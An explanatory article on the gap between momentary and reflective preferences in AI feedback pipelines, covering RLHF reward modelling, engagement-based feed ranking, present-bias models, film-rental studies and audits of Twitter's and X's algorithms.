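# Collecting reflective rather than momentary preferences in AI feedback pipelines

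## What is the difference between a momentary and a reflective preference?

Recommender systems, which select and order items such as the videos in a feed, and AI assistants, which answer requests in text, both learn from human feedback. People give most of this feedback on the spot, by clicking, watching, pressing a thumbs-up button or picking the better of two answers. They may judge differently once they have thought the matter over or seen how things turned out, so researchers and companies have also tried to collect these later judgments by surveying people, asking them to deliberate before rating, and asking them to rate in hindsight.

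Suppose a woman spends an hour one evening watching clips on a short-video app, likes six of them and goes to bed late. The next morning, she is tired, still hasn't answered a message from her sister, and says the hour was wasted.

Her six likes express momentary preferences. A momentary preference is what a person chooses or rates highly at the time, before thinking further or seeing the consequences. Her remark at breakfast expresses a reflective preference, which is what a person endorses after deliberation, with better information, or in hindsight. Neither has to be a mistake, and she may well have enjoyed all six clips. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe someone who enjoys a film and wishes that she didn't. They call this a guilty pleasure and add that having one does not imply wanting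 to be rid of it. So her remark doesn't settle what the app should do. She might want different clips, the same clips for twenty minutes, or no change.

A separate distinction, between revealed and stated preferences, concerns how we learn what a person prefers. An observer infers a revealed preference from behaviour, an idea that Ashton and Franklin trace to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. A person gives a stated preference in answer to a question. Both have well-known weaknesses, since people can only choose among the options they have, and the wording of a question sways their answers.

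Asking people what they prefer doesn't necessarily make them reflect. Suppose an app asks a viewer whether a video was worth her time as soon as it ends. Researchers call this an item-level survey, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines as a user's response to a question about a specific item. If she taps "yes", her stated preference is as momentary as a like, because she gives it in the same mood, with the same information and after no more thought. Behaviour can also be reflective, even though it isn't a stated preference.

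| | Momentary | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed | Watching one more clip; liking it | Deleting the app after a week of weighing it up |
| Stated | Tapping "yes" on a survey as the clip ends | Saying the next morning that the hour was wasted |

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, give a further reason for keeping stated and reflective preferences apart: people often cannot produce a reflective preference on demand. Their goals compete, their interests shift, and a fast feed leaves them little time to notice that something is off. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts viewers to reflect while they scroll. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who received the prompts refined their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times in a group that had to take the initiative. The prompted users' first stated preferences were clearly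 not final, although the trial was small and the prompts may have created some of the changes they seemed to reveal.

A person's welfare is how well her life goes for her, and it may differ from every preference she reports. The woman may be too hard on herself at breakfast, and the hour may have been the rest she needed after a bad day. Or it may have done her more harm than she realises. Her reflective preference is evidence about her welfare, but someone would have to establish how strong that evidence is.

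### How a chatbot learns from ratings

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce outputs that people rate higher or choose more often. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model that predicts human ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

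Human judgment enters at the middle step. A rater typically sees two answers to the same request side by side and picks the better one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the other one. Some early projects offered raters eight grades of preference between the two answers, but developers reduced these to a simple choice for training. In chat products, users can also press thumbs up or thumbs down under a single answer.

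To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Give each answer a score $r$. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training reverses the calculation, inferring scores from choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. The training program adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the gap settles near 1.

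The formula doesn't account for how raters reached their choice, so the conditions of rating matter a great deal. Seventy-three votes cast after a five-second glance produce the same gap as seventy-three votes cast after an afternoon of checking, and the chatbot is trained on that gap either way.

This method has long used quick judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer. That is plenty of time to judge a robot's backflip, because whatever makes the flip good or bad is visible in the clip, but a reader may need weeks to find out whether advice about a lease was good.

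Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This accounts for random errors but not for a bias that most hurried raters share, because the reward model learns that bias as if it were part of what people want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident answer even though it is wrong. It warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, since raters make these judgments under instructions and time pressure.

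A rater usually judges a chatbot's answer shortly after reading it and before anyone has acted on it. Although this pipeline consists largely of asking people what they prefer, the stated preferences it collects are still momentary.

### How a feed learns from behaviour

A feed relies mainly on revealed preferences. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, explain that a recommender generally estimates how much a user likes an item from what that user and others have clicked, viewed or otherwise consumed. The alternative is to ask directly, which takes the user's time and attention.

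*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a simplified outline of what happens when someone opens the app. The system gathers a wide set of candidate items, gives each one a score, and then rearranges the list so that the feed as a whole has properties such as variety. The scoring step does most of the personal tailoring. For every candidate, a model predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions, among them liking, sharing and lingering. These actions on an item go by the name of engagement. A value function then combines the predictions, usually together with signals of other kinds, into one ranking score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

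$$V = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

where each $p$ is the predicted probability of an action and each $w$ is the weight that the platform attaches to it.

Twitter's weights became public in 2023, when the company released parts of its ranking code. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports an interpretation of them by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. By his interpretation, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75 retweets.

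A hypothetical example shows how much these weights can affect ranking. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 1% chance of replying. Counting only those three actions, post A scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.34. Post B has a 30% chance of a like, the same 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.027, or about 0.20. Post A ranks higher even though the user is three times as likely to like post B.

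The formula also gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The Institute also noted that platforms change their weights often, so the 2023 figures are best read as an illustration. X, the renamed Twitter, describes a newer version of its feed in which a model still predicts engagement probabilities for each post and the final score is a weighted combination of them.

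People make judgments at two points in this pipeline. The user acts during the clip or within seconds of it, though in the case of watch time she may not be judging anything and may just not have stopped watching. The platform's staff set the weights, so they, not users, decide that a reply is worth 27 retweets. The sum can also include a predicted survey answer, but the staff set its weight too.

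By ten o'clock, the app in the example has logged an hour of watching and six likes, but it has no record of what the woman says at breakfast.

### Thought, information and time

By morning, she had thought about the evening as a whole rather than clip by clip, she had learned of its bad effects on her, and about ten hours had passed, during which her urge to watch the next clip had faded. In ordinary life, more thought, information and time tend to come together, so it is hard to tell which changed her mind.

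Thinking more about a question means making more use of the facts one already has. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on research suggesting that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations by reflecting, which turns vaguely held values into definite wants. If that is right, a person who quickly rates something unfamiliar may not yet have much of a preference to report.

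Having more information often means knowing the consequences of a choice. Boutilier and colleagues observe that recommenders usually treat the item as the outcome, whereas people often value an item for what it later makes possible. A buyer compares cameras by their specifications, but she wants good pictures of her children playing sport. Her rating in the shop is foresight feedback because it rests on her prediction of how the pictures will come out. If she rates the camera after seeing the pictures, or a realistic simulation of them, she gives hindsight feedback.

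People's preferences can change with time even when they don't think harder or learn anything. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people plan to wait for a better reward while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the choice approaches. Hunger and arousal also temporarily change what people want. People can be distant from the moment before or after it, so the woman's plan on Sunday may agree with her regret on Tuesday, and both may conflict with what she does on Monday night. But waiting can lose information, since by Tuesday she may have forgotten which clips made her laugh.

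The three can pull apart. A tenant whose heating has failed asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord and gets two drafts, one fierce and one mild. She prefers the fierce one at once. Now change a single condition at a time:

- She studies both drafts for twenty minutes, knowing no more than before. She notices that only the fierce one cites the relevant clause of her lease, and she prefers it more firmly.
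- A neighbour rings two minutes later to say that the landlord has booked a plumber for tomorrow. She switches to the mild draft immediately, with no need to ponder.
- She leaves the letter overnight, gives it no thought and hears no news. In the morning her anger has gone, the fierce draft embarrasses her, and she picks the mild one, missing clause and all.

Each of her later judgments has some claim to be the reflective one. A developer who collected only careful same-day ratings would train the chatbot towards fierce letters, while one who collected only next-day ratings would train it towards mild ones. "More reflective" is therefore too coarse a description of a feedback method. Deliberating before rating adds thought, but the rater still doesn't know the consequences. A simulated outcome adds information with hardly any delay. A next-day survey adds time, along with any thinking the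 rater did and anything they learned in between. A survey that pops up as the clip ends adds very little thought, information or time.

### The informed-desire ideal

The hope that better conditions yield a better guide to what is good for someone has precedents in philosophy. On informed-desire accounts, a person's good consists in what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. The economist John Harsanyi, in his 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", distinguished the preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her true preferences, which she would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Peter Railton,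 in "Facts and Values" (1986), tied a person's good to what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. For example, a woman who already knew every clip by heart would not want to watch them, but she might still want her tired, less informed self to watch them for twenty minutes.

Philosophers dispute whether any such account correctly describes what is good for a person. As definitions, though, these accounts explain why thought and information are part of the distinction. Elapsed time doesn't matter in itself under these definitions, so a night's delay favours the later judgment only to the extent that it lets a distorting mood pass or gives the person time to learn facts and reconsider.

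## Why do people choose things they would not endorse on reflection?

Economists attribute much of the conflict between the woman's Sunday plans and her Monday night scrolling to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now.

### Present bias

In the standard economic model, people discount later benefits at a constant rate. Each further week of delay shrinks a benefit by the same proportion, so waiting alone never reverses a ranking. As Crawford (2014) explains in *Now or Later?*, someone who discounts this way and prefers 10 units of benefit now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26.

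Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one parameter that allows such reversals. Let $u_t$ be the benefit a person gets at time $t$, with costs counted as negative. At time $t$ she chooses as if to maximise

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

The ordinary discount factor, $\delta$, applies for every period of delay, while the present-bias factor, $\beta$, applies once to all future outcomes. Setting $\beta = 1$ restores the standard model. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, reports estimates of 0.70 for $\beta$ and 0.96 a year for $\delta$, based on households that built up retirement savings while carrying credit-card debt at about 14% interest.

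Suppose a clip gives the woman 5 units of utility on Monday night, but the tiredness it causes takes away 7 on Tuesday. Let $\beta$ be 0.6, and let $\delta$ be 1, since ordinary discounting hardly matters overnight.

- On Sunday, both the pleasure and the cost lie in the future, so the clip scores 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2. She plans to skip it.
- On Monday night, the pleasure is immediate and the clip scores 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8. She watches it.
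- On Tuesday, she weighs both days equally and the clip scores 5 − 7 = −2. She wishes she hadn't watched it.

She knew about the tiredness all along. The Tuesday score needs an extra assumption because the formula covers only the present and the future. Hindsight can also be biased toward the present. If she counted only how she felt on Tuesday, the clip would score −7, and she would regret a clip that had been worth 9 just as much.

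Present bias also doesn't put every choice in doubt. With a cost of 7, she watches any clip on Monday that is worth more than 4.2, while on Sunday she would have approved only those worth more than 7. Her two judgments conflict only over clips worth between 4.2 and 7.

Economists call people sophisticated if they foresee the reversal and naive if they don't. Crawford describes a study of health clubs whose members paid $75 a month and went about four times, or $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. Present bias alone can't explain this, because people who foresaw how seldom they would go wouldn't have bought the membership. Similarly, a naive user of the video app opens it on Monday planning to watch two clips, even though the same plan failed the Monday before.

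### Two decision-makers in one session

A feed offers hundreds of small choices in a row, and the user may hardly notice making most of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model such a session. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips or been hoping that someone would take them away. In the model, the platform aims to make users happy but observes only how long they stay.

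Each user consists of two decision-makers, an impulsive one ("system 1") and a deliberating one ("system 2"). Kleinberg and colleagues count the deliberating self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, an assumption that not everyone would grant. Four quantities describe a session:

- $\bar v$, the value of the content: what an average item is worth to the deliberating self while she still wants more.
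- $q$, the span: the probability, after each item, that she still wants another.
- $p$, the moreishness: the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
- $W$, the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.

The deliberating self decides whether to open the app. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item has hooked the impulsive self, the next one begins. Otherwise, the deliberating self decides whether to stay.

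The session then has two phases. In the first, she still wants more. She watches one item for certain, a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, which adds up to $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Each one leaves her better off by $\bar v - W$. The second phase starts when she has had enough. She now gets nothing from the content, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. She watches one unwanted item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$ and so on, for an average of $p/(1-p)$. Each of these costs her $W$. Adding the phases together gives the expected session length $T$ and the expected utility $S$:

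$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the deliberating self never opens the app, so both quantities are zero. Moreishness and span both lengthen the session, but moreishness lowers its utility, while span raises it as long as the content is worth more than the alternative. A platform that measures only $T$ can't tell which of the two it has increased.

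Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with food. Junk food is very moreish but not very nourishing, and salad is the reverse. The following example uses made-up numbers and gives both kinds of content the same value per wanted item ($\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$), so they differ only in span and moreishness. The platform then changes each in a way that lengthens sessions by a fifth.

| | Salad, before | Salad, after | Junk food, before | Junk food, after |
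|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span $q$ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moreishness $p$ | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Items she wanted | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Items she didn't want | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Session length | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Utility | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The two changes look the same in the session logs, though one made the user happier and the other removed what little benefit she still got from the app. If the platform raises moreishness above 0.80, her expected utility falls below zero and she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. To the platform, engagement seems to rise steadily until the user suddenly goes "cold turkey".

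That result depends on the user correctly estimating what a visit is worth to her. A naive user who underestimates $p$ would keep opening the app after its utility had turned negative, so her continued visits would not show that she was benefiting.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose the span is 0.5 and value rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 2 + 2p$. At $p = 0$, the user watches two items and gets a utility of 2. At $p = 0.5$, she watches three and gets her maximum utility of 3. At $p = 0.75$, she watches five and her utility falls back to 2. The platform would keep raising $p$ to about 0.84, where sessions average 7.4 items and her utility is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility up to a point, but the platform can't tell from session lengths where that point is.

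Engagement can be a poor guide to utility even for someone with no impulsive self. A good repair video might be worth 4 and have a span of 0.5, so she watches two and gets a utility of 6. If the platform replaces it with a drawn-out series worth 1.5 an episode with a span of 0.9, she watches ten episodes and gets a utility of 5. She stays longer because it takes her longer to get what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most useful content, it is either more moreish or, as here, longer in span and lower in value. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

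### What a small survey can add

Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has, and then deciding how far to trust its behavioural data. The simplest check is whether changes that raise engagement also raise users' reported satisfaction.

A more refined check compares users' ratings of short and long sessions. In the model, utility eventually falls as sessions get longer if moreishness exceeds span, and eventually rises if span exceeds moreishness. With the "before" figures in the table, a three-item session of junk food is worth about 2.2 on average and a ten-item session about −1.5, while salad sessions of the same lengths are worth 6 and 20. A few hundred honest ratings, spread over sessions of different lengths, might reveal a contrast that large, but data on session length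 alone would not, however much was collected.

The platform can also ask users how long they had meant to stay. If people wanted two items and watched five, setting $p/(1-p)$ equal to the three extra items gives $p = 0.75$. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising this regretted time, since a user who never opens the app has none. In the example of content that is both enjoyable and hard to stop watching, the user was also best off with some unwanted viewing.

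All of this requires people's answers to reflect what they think after deliberating, which a survey that pops up as the session ends may not capture.

Some behaviour outside the ordinary session log can also help identify moreish content. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose suggesting breaks to users. Those who still want more will carry on after a break, but those who were only hooked get a chance to leave, so frequent departures straight after a break point to moreish content. Autoplay should prolong sessions most where the content is most moreish. These predictions are theoretical, and the model leaves out habit, although repeated use may change what a person wants.

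### Films for tonight and films for next week

Both models predict that people will choose differently for now than for later. Researchers first tested this mostly with money, asking people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Laibson lists several problems with such tests, including that people may doubt the later payment will arrive and that they needn't spend the money on the day they get it. Cheung and colleagues (2020) note that several recent studies found no present bias for money, but their own study of 697 low-income Chinese high-school students found a strong bias for both money and food. The students' biases for money and food were only moderately correlated, so we may learn little about how people scroll from their choices about money.

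Choosing a film is closer to choosing what to view in a feed. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, either one at a time, shortly before watching, or all at once. Laibson reports that the 24 films included *Schindler's List* (highbrow) and *Four Weddings and a Funeral* (lowbrow). He also reports that 66% of people picked a lowbrow film when choosing for the same night, compared with 37% when choosing for the following week and 29% for the week after that.

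Present bias can affect the choice between a comedy and *Schindler's List* even if neither film does harm. In Laibson's worked example, the comedy gives 7 units of enjoyment at once, while *Schindler's List* gives 4 at once and 4 later. With $\beta = 0.5$, the viewer prefers the comedy for tonight, by 7 to 6, but *Schindler's List* for next week, by 4 to 3.5. Hunt Stilwell, in an email that Farrell (2004) published in *More on Netflix*, objected to calling a comedy a vice because the two kinds of film hardly differ in their downsides for the viewer, but the example doesn't depend on such a difference.

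Variety seeking, as well as present bias, affected choices in the experiment. Read and Loewenstein (1995) had already found in *Diversification Bias* that people seek more variety when they choose several items together than when they choose each one just before consuming it. Someone who picks three films at once may include a serious one for variety. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman expected and found both effects, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from timing alone.

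Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern in everyday life. They used four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. For a flat monthly fee, customers could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. They made an ordered list of films they wanted, and the company posted the next one whenever they returned one. The list therefore recorded their choices for the future, and their returns roughly indicated what they chose to watch once the discs were at home.

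Milkman and colleagues paid 145 American volunteers to rate a sample of films for short-term and long-term value, in order to place films on a scale from "want" to "should". They then used features such as genre and age to estimate a score for all 17,258 films in the company's catalogue. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation it scored closer to "should". By that estimate, she would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

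They also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film first 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was less of a "should" film. After adjusting for the customer and the films' lengths, the gap was 1.3 percentage points. A taste for variety is a less likely explanation here than in the experiment, because the customers had already rented both films and were only choosing which to watch first.

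The effect is small. Customers reversed more than one pair in ten even when present bias predicted no reversal, so most reversals must have had other causes. Milkman and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because some customers will have watched the first film before the second arrived, so had no chance to reverse. But when they analysed customers one by one, only 55% kept "should" films longer than "want" films.

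Milkman and colleagues also considered whether people held on to the serious films because they liked them more. However, the more of a "should" a film was, the less often customers rented it. Another possibility is that people sensibly keep a serious film at hand for the rare evening when they are in the mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against this because the effect weakened with experience. It was about 1.3%, rather than 2.1%, for a customer with one standard deviation more past rentals. That is suggestive, but people who got better at predicting their moods would show the same decline. In a separate survey, 121 people explained why they had returned films out of order. 64.5% said that the "want" film was more appealing when the moment came, and 31.4% said that they were saving the other for the right mood.

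Both film studies compare a plan with a later choice. A plan is only one kind of reflective judgment, and neither study recorded which film people were glad afterwards to have watched.

### Telling self-control failure from its rivals

Suppose the woman says on Sunday that she wants documentaries, then watches comedy clips on Monday. She may have failed to control herself, changed her mind, been in a different mood, or given an answer on Sunday that made her sound serious. Each explanation predicts something different if the app asks her on Monday night to choose for the following Monday.

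| Explanation | Behaviour that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Self-control failure | In the same mood and with the same information, she picks clips for tonight and documentaries for next Monday |
| Change of mind | After learning something new, she picks clips for tonight and for next Monday |
| Change of mood | Her picks for both dates vary with how tired or stressed she is when she chooses |
| Wish to look good | She says "documentaries" when the answer has no consequences, but picks clips when it decides what the app will show her |

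Experiments must vary the date and the mood separately, because people usually make a choice for tonight in tonight's mood. Crawford describes an experiment that did this by asking 13 long-term heroin addicts taking buprenorphine, a medicine that reduces craving, how much an extra dose was worth to them. Just after their regular dose, they valued an extra one at $50 if they could have it that day and $35 if they had to wait five days. Shortly before their regular dose, when craving was stronger, the figures were $75 and $60. Immediacy therefore added $15 and craving added $25. Patients would receive the extra dose only after their regular one, so their craving when asked was no guide to how much they would want it. The sample was tiny and the setting extreme, but an experimenter who had compared only the $75 with the $35 would have attributed the whole $40 difference to present bias.

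Willingness to accept a limit is further evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who expects to give in has a reason to block clips in advance, while someone who has changed her mind about them or expects her mood to vary does not. In one study that Crawford describes, 37 of 51 professionals on a course set themselves binding deadlines, with a grade penalty for lateness, even though they could have left all their papers until the end of term. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more users switch on break reminders as a platform increases engagement with its feed, the extra engagement is probably making those users worse off.

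A refusal to commit is harder to interpret. Crawford remarks that people seldom seek out commitments for their own sake. Naive people see no need for them, and others may want to stay flexible in case their plans change. Accepting a limit doesn't prove that a person would otherwise have given in, either. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave people a tedious task and asked whether they wanted access to a tempting story. She then randomly decided whether they got their choice, so some who had asked for the story to be removed had to face it anyway. This design can identify people who would resist temptation but find resisting unpleasant. A feed's logs would show no lapse by such a user, even though the temptation had made her evening worse.

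A single reversal is also weak evidence, whatever its apparent cause. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, repeatedly measured how people discounted the future and found that the same person's discounting varied systematically. A platform would need to see the woman choose clips for tonight and documentaries for next week on several Mondays before it could reasonably attribute the pattern to present bias.

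Checking whether a user says she wants documentaries only to look serious requires a different test, in which her answer has consequences. Suppose the app tells her on Sunday that her reply will determine what it shows her for the whole of the next week, so choosing documentaries means a week without clips. If she still chooses them, she probably means it, though she may not feel the same way on other days.

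## How far does engagement with a feed diverge from what users say they want?

In "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement", published in November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He gave no figures. Outside researchers have since measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter, on its successor X and in a mock news feed. Their results range from no gap to a gap in about nine people out of ten, depending on what they counted.

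### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking algorithm Twitter used in February 2023. They preregistered the study, which means they fixed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

Milli and colleagues compared two Twitter timelines for the same user at the same moment. Twitter ordered the personalised timeline mainly by predicted engagement, while the chronological one showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Someone who follows a hundred angry people will see an angry feed however Twitter ranks it. Because the user's choice of accounts shaped both timelines, the differences between them come mostly from the ranking and from the tweets the algorithm added from accounts the user didn't follow.

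The 806 participants were American adults from a crowd-working site who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's personalised timeline while hiding the page. The researchers fetched the ten latest tweets for the chronological timeline, then showed participants both sets mixed together in random order. Some people took part in several waves, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys of about half an hour each.

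For every tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which Milli and colleagues scored as 1, 0 and −1. Participants also judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether the tweet was political. The longer preprint that Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title gives the raw answers:

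| | Chronological timeline | Personalised timeline |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: "yes" | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: "no" | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: "yes" | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: "no" | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (measured across participants' average answers). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological timeline by 0.18 standard deviations. This political gap is still small. It equals 0.065 on the scale from −1 to 1, as if one in 15 of the algorithm's political tweets had dropped a step, from "yes" to "indifferent" or from "indifferent" to "no".

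The personalised timeline contained about as many political tweets as the chronological one, but the algorithm selected angrier ones. Participants saw anger in 62% of them, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline. Tweets in the personalised timeline were also more partisan and more often hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure, and they left participants feeling worse about that side by 0.17 standard deviations. These were reactions to single tweets and may not last. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues found no significant effects of the ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

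Milli and colleagues used Twitter's ranking as a stand-in for engagement and did not record what participants clicked. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological timeline. The audit therefore tests what people get from engagement-based ranking, but it can't measure how often the same person clicks on a tweet and then says she doesn't want more like it.

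The ranking may also have reflected more than engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 1,387 times in the personalised timelines, filling about 8% of the slots, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news outlet Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added code to promote his tweets, and Musk denied it. If the allegation is true, part of the difference between the timelines had little to do with predicted engagement.

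The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% compared with 43%), so the averages may not hold for Twitter as a whole.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. They kept the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest and broke ties at random. In a variant, they broke ties in favour of tweets that expressed no hostility to the other political side. They had not preregistered these analyses. The table gives differences from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

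| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference, random ties | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

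Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, and readers' happiness rose. The figures in the bottom row are large partly because the same answers were used to choose the tweets and to score the result. A platform would have to predict people's answers about tweets they hadn't rated, and some predictions would be wrong.

Still, the bottom row gives a sense of how much better the ranking could have been. On the scale from −1 to 1, Twitter's ranking raised the average answer by 0.023 over the chronological timeline, while picking tweets by stated preference raised it by 0.396. Twitter's algorithm thus achieved about 6% of the improvement possible with the same tweets and perfect knowledge of people's answers. By this measure, engagement-based ranking looks much further from stated preference than the comparison with the chronological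 timeline suggests.

Hostility fell partly because participants turned down tweets from their political opponents. With random tie-breaking, the simulated feed contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much hostility toward the other side as Twitter's feed. Ranking tweets this way might show people more of what they already agree with. Twitter's algorithm had the opposite effect on left-leaning participants. In their personalised timelines, 16% of political tweets leaned right, compared with 8% in their chronological timelines.

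This cost may be avoidable. Participants answered "yes" to more than 60% of tweets. Since the two timelines overlapped by two or three tweets, a typical participant rated about 18 different tweets and approved about 11. The simulation therefore often chose at random among tweets the participant had rated equally. Choosing the less hostile ones instead brought hostility below the chronological timeline's level without making the feed any less wanted (right-hand column). Milli and colleagues report that this variant also avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. But it worked because they added a goal that participants hadn't stated. A simple survey leaves many ties, so the platform's staff have to decide how to break them.

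The pool of tweets was also small, and Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of it. People might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if the pool had more of them. Ranking by stated preference also does not always favour a person's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that engagement-based ranking increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. This may be because people favour their own race or religion without thinking but favour their own political side deliberately. If so, asking people what they want would correct the first bias but preserve the second.

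### Likes, reposts and replies on X

Researchers can also judge a feed against a person's general values. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants described their values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from "For You", X's algorithmic feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

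Epstein and colleagues then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared the results with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the 19 values are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that fitted those values less well. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed and −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The algorithm promoted posts expressing conformity, security and tradition over posts expressing care and concern for others.

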